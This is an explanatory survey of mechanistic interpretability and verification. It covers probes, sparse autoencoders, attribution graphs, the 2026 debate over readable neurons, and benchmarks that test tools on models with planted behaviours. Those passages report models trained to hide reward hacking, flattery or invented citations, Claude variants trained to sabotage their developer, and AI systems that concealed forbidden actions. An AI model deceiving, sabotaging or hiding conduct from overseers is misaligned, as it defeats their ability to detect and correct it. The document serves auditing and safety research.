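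Vehicle also connects the network's property to a proof about the system around it. An engineer might have a verifier prove that a controller always brakes within a certain distance, and then prove in a proof assistant that a car with any such controller never hits a wall. According to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), Vehicle can now export to several proof assistants, including Isabelle. In the export to Imandra, the network's property is stated as an axiom, which is accepted without proof. If the network verifier was wrong, the theorem about the car is unsupported, even if the proof assistant checked the rest correctly.

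*TorchLean* (2026) describes how to reduce this dependence by defining the network inside Lean and having Lean check the evidence from outside tools against that definition. The proof does not cover the fast routines that run the network on real hardware, so the rounding problem remains.

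## Reverse engineering of trained networks

A neural network verifier can prove that no small change to an image will change a classifier's answer, but the proof doesn't explain the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for an explanation in the network's weights. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the aim is to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode. Researchers have come close to this with very small networks, but in large language models they have explained only parts of some computations. Since October 2026, they have debated whether the main obstacle they had assumed is real.

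### Weights as a compiled program

Security engineers often have to understand a program from only its compiled binary, a long string of bytes without names or comments. Chris Olah compared interpretability to this task in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022). A network's weights correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs it, its activations to the contents of memory, and its features to variables. A feature is a property of the input or the computation that a network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in a picture.

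Tests reach only a tiny share of a program's possible inputs, so reverse engineers read its code, which is a finite description of its behaviour on a huge number of inputs. A trained network's weights are also a finite description of its behaviour. Olah considered the objection that one only has to understand realistic inputs, and replied that even these vary in too many ways, since any object can enter a picture from any side.

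The statement `y = x + 5` means nothing to someone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` stand for. Reverse engineers therefore divide memory into variables and work out what each one holds. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects another, so people can understand it only if they understand both activations. Olah considered dividing memory into meaningful variables more important than modularity. A program written as one giant function would be hard to read, but he described as "terrifying" a program whose memory didn't divide this way.

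The analogy with compiled programs has limits. Most of the variables a programmer chose survive compilation in some form, but a network's features come from training rather than from anyone's choice, so there may be no tidy set to recover. Each machine instruction also reads or writes only a few memory locations, whereas a neuron typically takes input from every neuron in the layer before it.

The programmer's usual tools have rough counterparts:

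| Tool for programs | Nearest tool for networks | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disassembler: turns bytes into instructions | Sparse autoencoder or transcoder: splits a layer's activity into features | The processor's manual defines the instructions. The features come from a second trained model and are approximate. |
| Breakpoint: halts the program to display its variables | Reading activations at one layer, often with a probe | Activations have no names, and a probe can find information that the network never uses. |
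| Stack trace: lists the calls that led to a crash | Attribution graph: lists the features that led to an output | The trace is an exact record. The graph describes an approximate copy of the network. |
| Edit and rerun | Ablation, activation patching, steering | One edit can change many behaviours, and other parts of the network can make up for it. |

### Probes, ablation and patching

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. To find out whether a language model represents tense, a researcher runs the model on sentences labelled "past" or "present" and records the list of activations a at one layer. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that w · a + b is positive for the past and negative for the present. If the probe also works on new sentences, the layer contains information about tense. But the model may not use this information, and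 the probe may have detected something else, such as sentence length, if the past-tense examples happened to be longer.

Ablation removes or replaces the activity of part of a network to test whether that part matters. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* describes two early examples. In 2018 David Bau and colleagues removed trees and windows from computer-generated pictures by switching off particular neurons. In 2020 Jacob Hilton and colleagues ablated features of a game-playing agent so that it stopped reacting to one kind of enemy but kept its other skills.

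Activation patching replaces a part's activity with its activity on another input. A researcher could run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and store the activations, then run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and copy a single stored activation into this second run. The effect is

(patched − second) / (first − second),

where each term is the probability of "Paris" in that run. If the probability is 0.9 in the first run, 0.1 in the second and 0.5 with the patch, the effect is one half.

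Both methods can miss components that back each other up. Suppose a network raises an alarm when either of two neurons is active, and a picture activates both. Ablating either one alone leaves the alarm on, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Testing combinations quickly becomes impractical, because 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples.

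A third kind of edit, called steering, adds a fixed list of numbers (a steering vector) to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. It often works, which has encouraged the view that each feature is a direction among the activations and that its strength is the distance along that direction. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, added together, steered towards an unrelated one. By contrast, doubling a program variable that holds a temperature still gives a temperature. Hewitt built these vectors on purpose, so the results show that a direction's meaning can change with its strength, but not how often this happens with ordinary features.

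### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A network's neurons are the most obvious candidates for its variables. But early researchers found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The most famous one, in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues also presented a circuit (a set of connected parts that carries out an identifiable computation) in which a car feature seemed to be spread over neurons that detect dogs. Their explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated features into the same ones.

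Such packing is possible because features can share numbers without sharing a direction. Three features fit into two numbers if their directions point 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

When only feature 2 is active, the two numbers are (−0.5, 0.87). A neuron with input weights d₁ then receives −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, the correct output when feature 1 is absent. When features 1 and 2 are active together, the neuron receives 0.5 instead of the 1 it would receive from feature 1 alone. The packing therefore works well as long as few features are active at once.

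A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations a as a sum of a few directions out of a long list:

f = ReLU(Wa + b)

â = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here f₁ to fₘ are the strengths of the m features, the directions d₁ to dₘ all have length 1, and training determines W, b, c and the directions. The first part of the loss penalises a poor reconstruction â, and the second penalises using many features. The researcher chooses λ to balance them. Usually m is much larger than the number of activations, so that each feature can have its own direction. People or language models then name each feature from the texts on which it is strongest.

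Replacing a with its reconstruction â makes a language model's predictions worse. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated that, with the best autoencoders of the time, the predictions became about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate was for one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a circuit takes several. A disassembler with this fault would produce code that ran much worse than the original when recompiled.

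### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point but not how a layer produced it. A transformer alternates attention with blocks of ordinary neurons, called MLP blocks. Each adds its result to the residual stream, a running list of numbers at every position in the text that later layers read. A transcoder learns to compute an MLP block's output from the block's input, again using a few of many features. Feature i reads the stream x along a direction eᵢ, takes the strength fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ), and adds the vector fᵢdᵢ to the stream.

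This doesn't cover attention, which moves information between positions. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) replaced all of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by adding two more kinds of transcoder. One reproduces the attention pattern (how strongly each position draws on each other position) with about 10 to 20 active features per piece of text. The other handles the information that attention moves.

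An attribution graph traces how features produced the output on a single prompt. The standard recipe with transcoders for the MLP blocks has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations and attention patterns.
2. Put transcoders in place of the MLP blocks, and add to each an error term equal to the difference between its output and the real one.
3. Hold the attention patterns fixed. Each feature's effect on the input of a later one is then a simple product. At the same position, feature i contributes fᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ) to feature j, so a strength of 3 and an overlap of 0.4 contribute 1.2.
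4. Trace the contributions back from the output word to the prompt and discard the weak ones.

The error terms make the numbers add up, but nobody knows what they represent. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why the model drew on one word rather than another.

### What the case studies established

Neel Nanda and colleagues published one of the most complete explanations of a trained network in 2023. Their network, a one-layer transformer with just over 200,000 weights, adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer the rest correctly.

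The network treats the numbers as positions on a clock with 113 hours. For a few whole numbers k, it represents each input a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/113. It then combines the inputs using the school formula

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its counterpart for the sine. Each possible answer c receives a score close to a weighted sum, over the chosen values of k, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

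Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With only one value of k, the runner-up would score about 0.9985, close enough to 1 to risk a wrong answer. With several values, a wrong answer that scores near 1 for one value scores much lower for others, so the right answer has a clearly higher total. Nanda's network used five values. When the team removed one of the five from the output, the error rose sharply, and when they removed everything except the five, the error fell.

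This is as close as interpretability has come to recovering source code. The formula explains why the network is right on pairs that were not in its training data, and anyone can run the network on all 12,769 pairs to check for exceptions. However, the account of how the neurons multiply cosines and sines was only approximate. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on the same task use a different method, so an explanation of one set of weights may not hold for another.

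In larger networks, researchers can test an explanation of one part by replacing that part with a version built from the explanation. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* reports that Nick Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt a large piece of an image network by hand in 2021 and spliced it back in. This is like replacing a compiled function with a new one written from its description. If the system still works, the description captures what the rest of the system needs from that part, at least on the inputs tested.

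Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, in March 2025. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features in the model itself with those for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model computes the state as an intermediate step.

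It doesn't show that the model always does so, or that it does nothing else. The same graph contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. One well-controlled intervention can show that a mechanism exists, but showing that nothing else matters requires accounting for the rest of the network on every relevant input. Researchers have been able to do this for the clock but not for Claude. For this reason, some researchers try to turn explanations into proofs.

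Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had chosen these prompts themselves, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. Even for the successful cases, they wrote that they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In tests on a smaller research model, a copy with transcoders in place of the MLP blocks predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. The graphs avoid this problem by adding the error terms, which leave an unexplained remainder wherever the copy is wrong.

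### The dispute over tangled neurons

Many of these methods exist because researchers believed that neurons were too tangled to study directly. In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, gave up that belief in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its best-known evidence, including the circuit from *Zoom In*. No later neuron reads out the combination of dog neurons that was thought to represent the car. The neuron for cats and cars seems to respond to a V shape they share.

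Cammarata attributes the apparent difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1 to its design and to weak tools. After he retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that have since become common, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the old version.

Cammarata audited Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, treating the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately and calling them poles. About 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of a model's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

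The new figure depends on what counts as one job. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth into related meanings "recursive generalisation" and doesn't count it as tangling. The figure also depends on how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata describes the audits as preliminary and warns against relying on the exact percentage.

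Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the claim in ways that depend less on judgement. The team used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many blocks of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen blocks to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing them.

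The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to distinguish from text about a topic such as Colorado. The 73% figure is better evidence, because it measures whether the description can substitute for the neuron. The 73% figure applies to strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues found to have most of the influence. They also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

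In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. They found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the name "John" both in texts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated functions if judged by the texts that activate it, but only one if judged by its output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

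This figure can't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because it counts occasions rather than neurons and comes from a different model. It also depends on the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to translate outputs into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the lens in July. It measures how a small change inside the model would change the model's later output, and averages this over many positions in many texts to produce one fixed translation for each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to spoil the average, and offer a corrected version. Shone and Dunlap checked their readings by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, where they mostly kept their meaning.

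Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had earlier found similar evidence. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they traced circuits directly through neurons and found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders.

### What readable neurons would leave unexplained

The strongest critics dispute the finding's importance more than the finding itself. Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, said the essay was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nanda also thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay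 little more than a hunch. Hilton, now at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

Cammarata's figure of 90% and Hilton's figure of 0.01% could both be right. Someone who knew what 90% of the variables in an operating system stood for would still have to work out what the system does with them. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

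The number of neurons involved is also large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's sparsity test to 23 open models to find how many neurons each needs per token (a word or piece of a word) if its loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%.

| Model family | Smallest and largest size | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion weights | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
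| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows fast enough that the number needed still rises. Goodfire's test had also left out one block of its model, which is active on every token. inneratom-ai finds that with this block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%. These results mean that an explanation of a single word may have to cover hundreds of thousands of readable parts, unless most turn out to be irrelevant to the question. They don't contradict the claim that each neuron has one job, which inneratom-ai has yet to test.

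The connections between neurons may be harder to read than the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that models pack features together in the residual stream, where space is scarcer, rather than in these neurons. This packing creates connections that serve no purpose, which Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call interference weights. In the example with three features in two numbers, the connection of −0.5 between features 1 and 2 exists only because they share space. Even someone with a perfect list of features would see connections in the weights that are useless or harmful to the model. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens of text.

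Interference can connect every pair of variables in a trained network, while dead code in a compiled program is usually less widespread. To separate real connections from interference, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps. The explanation therefore depends on the texts the researcher uses for scoring, whereas a reading of the weights was supposed to hold in every context.

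testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a related problem about Goodfire's results. People wanted to reverse engineer language models partly in order to foresee harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron's description comes from the texts that somebody collected, and its accuracy on ordinary text is weak evidence about unusual text. Tigges and colleagues partly answer this, because their agents used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

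### Tools for particular questions

The largest teams have turned away from complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress by experiment. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). That team's priorities are now to detect misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and to find the causes of unwanted actions. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

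Programmers seldom understand a whole operating system, and use a debugger to answer one question at a time. Simple tools often answer such questions about networks as well as elaborate ones. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose single neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that others had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

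## Experiments that test interpretability tools against known answers

An engineer can test a debugger on a program that sets a variable to 7. If the debugger displays another number, it has a fault. Researchers can seldom test interpretability tools this way, because they usually don't know the true explanation of a trained network. Exceptions include some very small networks, such as one that adds numbers modulo 113. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real transformers.

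Researchers test interpretability tools on cases where they know what a tool should find. They scramble a network's weights to erase what it learned, build a network around a known program, or train a model to show a particular behavior and check whether a tool reveals it. They also compare tools with simpler methods on practical tasks, where the true explanation doesn't matter.

### Networks with scrambled weights

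A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the classifier at all in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by replacing the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrawing the maps. Maps based on the plain gradient, which measures how much the answer's score changes when a pixel changes slightly, soon changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of this method, kept producing almost the same picture of a bird however many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using the network.

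Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but not generalise from. For these networks, the integrated gradients method still produced maps that traced the outlines of handwritten digits. The team warned that an analyst could mistake such a map for a real explanation.

A method that fails these tests cannot help anyone debug the weights, but a method that passes may still be wrong, because its maps can change with the weights and be misleading each time. The result also depends on the pictures used. If a picture shows a single object, a map of its edges looks right for almost any network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed.

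In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into features. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies that had random weights and so had learned nothing. They then had a language model describe each feature, and scored each description by how well it predicted which words activated the feature. In the larger models, features from the random copies often scored about as well as features from the trained ones.

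In the trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random copies tended to still respond to only one word or a few. These narrow features are easy to describe accurately, but the descriptions reveal nothing that the network has learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7–9% of the features and the fourth found 43%. The features they missed were mostly the rare ones. A good reconstruction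 is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The experiment assumes that features occur independently of one another, which is not true of real networks.

The team then trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B while keeping part of each one random. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. Its features were almost as easy to describe as those of a normal autoencoder (0.88 against 0.90) and at least as useful for changing single facts in the model's output. But this limit still leaves each feature a lot of freedom. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, and turning it 37 degrees towards that feature raises their cosine similarity to about 0.6.

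When the directions were completely fixed, the share of variation reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell from over 0.7 to about 0.6. So autoencoders learn something from real activations, but several of the usual scores barely reflect it. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of autoencoders in general.

### Transformers built from known programs

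*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. One program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". Researchers can examine the compiled network with an interpretability tool and compare the result with the program.

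Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to turn the weights of compiled transformers back into code. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs computed the same function as the original. This is close to what a decompiler does for ordinary software, but compiled transformers are unusually easy to read. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations in these transformers are zero and that none of the features are in superposition.

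Gupta and colleagues built 86 transformers that carry out known computations with more ordinary weights. Their training method swaps activations between inputs, as activation patching does. Suppose a program adds a and b and then multiplies the sum by c. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, it returns 9. Replacing the sum with 4 + 5, the sum from another input, makes it return 27. The training pushes the network to return 27 too when the part assigned to the sum receives its activations from that other input. Gupta and colleagues added the condition that the answer must stay at 9 when a part with no assigned role has its activations swapped. Without this condition, unassigned parts sometimes contributed to the answer, so the supposed circuit was incomplete.

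The team compared automatic methods for finding circuits on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, clearly beat a version of subnetwork probing, a rival method. An earlier study had left open which of the two was better. A faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching performed poorly, but a refined version rivalled ACDC.

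Each of these networks performs one small task and has too few features to need superposition, so the benchmark cannot test whether a tool can handle it. The training also forces each step of the program into a part of the network chosen in advance, unlike ordinary training. *Tracr* acknowledges that people will probably never compile a full language model. A tool's failure on these networks is therefore more informative than its success.

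### Models with planted behaviour

For full-size language models, researchers plant a behaviour instead of a circuit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

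The project's methods included sparse autoencoders and having the model write text outside its usual role, such as the user's next message. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good alternative to the autoencoders for examining the training data. The experiment shows that people can find a hidden objective, but one model and four teams are too few to show which tool was responsible.

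Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them repeat the game thousands of times. They trained each version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to have one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery, invented citations or a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it. Each combination produced one model, for a total of 56. In each run, the agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about its behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

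| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Reports from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering is the only tool in the table that acts on the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models. Interpretability tools as a whole helped most on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker protection against admissions, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger protection, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

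An autoencoder clearly helped in one case, where the agent was looking for a bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which showed features for regulation and criticism of government. But two of the prompting tools each raised this to 15 of 16.

A low score can also result from a poor version of a tool. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better version that found 83–91% of the behaviours in the models trained on documents, compared with 42–44% without steering. The best prompting tool had found about as many in the same models (83–87%).

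Some of the benchmark's models may not have a clear behaviour to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of AuditBench's smaller models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed the planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original model did.

AuditBench is also easier than a real audit because every model has something to find and wrong guesses carry no penalty. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions as controls. A human researcher with an automated tester classified all five correctly, but the tester's summaries and scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The team had not trained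 the saboteurs to hide, and the audit examined their behaviour, not their internals.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses many more models than AuditBench. The researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might be given ten facts about a car and decide whether to buy it, using a rule that depends on only one to four of those facts. Some models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and others were not trained to explain their decisions. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

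When the models explained their decisions accurately, asking them worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they gave a false explanation or none, gradient-based methods improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The gradients seemed to track which facts affected the decision, whereas the other tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt. Zhong and colleagues warn that a tool can seem to reveal hidden knowledge in experiments where a well-chosen question would have revealed it too.

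### Planted and ordinary behaviour

Planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that arises in ordinary training, because training a finished model on one narrow behaviour can leave an obvious trace. For example, if researchers train a model to keep a word secret, the word may be active inside the model at the start of a reply even when the conversation is unrelated to it. A tool that lists active concepts will then reveal the word.

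Planting a known answer in a model can also damage the model and make it harder to interpret. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of *Pando*'s models on the same rules with a method that did less harm to their general abilities. They then reran the logit lens, which reads a layer's activity as if it were the model's final prediction. The lens's results improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a separate collection of 19 models with harmless quirks, the lens also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. These are correlations, but they suggest that some of the lens's poor results in *Pando* came from how the models were trained.

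Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function that rounds down a random fraction of the parameter `max` and adds the parameter `min`. When `max` is 10 and `min` is 2, the result lies between 2 and 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, usually 2 to 9. After an AI agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma got the range wrong in only 1 of 30, so the names had evidently caused most of the errors. Such an experiment shows whether a particular change to the prompt removes a behaviour, but doesn't reveal the behaviour's whole cause.

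Another AI model then predicted the outcomes of many such experiments from the original conversation, with or without interpretability tools. None of the three tools improved its predictions. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two described activations in ordinary language. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One of the language tools stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where a link existed.

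All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier games with planted behaviour. This suggests that such games overstate how useful the tools are, but doesn't prove it, because the earlier task was to find an unknown quirk and this one was to predict the effect of a given edit. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded methods that change activations, such as patching, because these come close to running the experiment itself. Their experiment therefore did not test the kind of intervention that changed Claude's answer from Austin to Sacramento.

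### Comparisons with simpler methods

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simpler method, a linear probe on the activations, at detecting harmful requests to a language model. Some of the requests were disguised with tricks that were absent from the training data. The team had expected a classifier based on a few autoencoder features to cope better with new tricks, because it would rely less on accidental patterns. The autoencoders did help the team find accidental patterns in its data quickly, but the team thought simpler methods might have found them too. Because of this and similar results elsewhere, the team made improving autoencoders a lower research priority.

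In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found that simple methods detected accidental patterns and poor data about as well as autoencoders did. They report in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

Marks objected that DeepMind's test did not measure how well autoencoders separate concepts, because a classifier restricted to a few features might not perform much better on new data even if the features were perfect. A DeepMind researcher replied that detecting harmful requests is a task people care about, so a clear loss to probes still counts against autoencoders. Marks agreed that autoencoders are more like a way to group similar activity than a way to find the model's true variables.

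Marks expects interpretability to be most useful where no labelled examples isolate the problem. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues studied a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the features that people recognised as related to gender, which required no examples labelled by gender. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected but still thinks the approach could work on problems without such a shortcut.

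The DeepMind researcher thought that autoencoders were most useful for suggesting explanations, which people can then test by other means. Simple alternatives can also suggest explanations. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases in which a tool that describes activations in words had suggested why a model behaved as it did. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to show that such tools never suggest anything new.

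## Proofs built on an explanation of how a network works

Researchers can also test an explanation by using it in a proof. If they know how a network finds its answers, they should be able to prove that it is usually right without running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to use such proofs to measure how good an explanation is.

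When a network has finitely many possible inputs, there are always two ways to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. The first is to run the network on every input and count the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. The second is to note that accuracy can't be below zero, which takes no computation but is useless. An explanation of the network is good if it allows a proof that is much shorter than the first and gives a much stronger bound than the second.

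Each of these proofs consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program reads the network's weights and returns a number, and the argument shows that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because the argument holds whether or not the explanation is correct. If the explanation is wrong, the program returns a low number, often zero. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method can grade explanations from any source for both accuracy and simplicity.

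### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different set of random starting weights, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers have one attention operation and no MLP block. On average, they give the correct answer for 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

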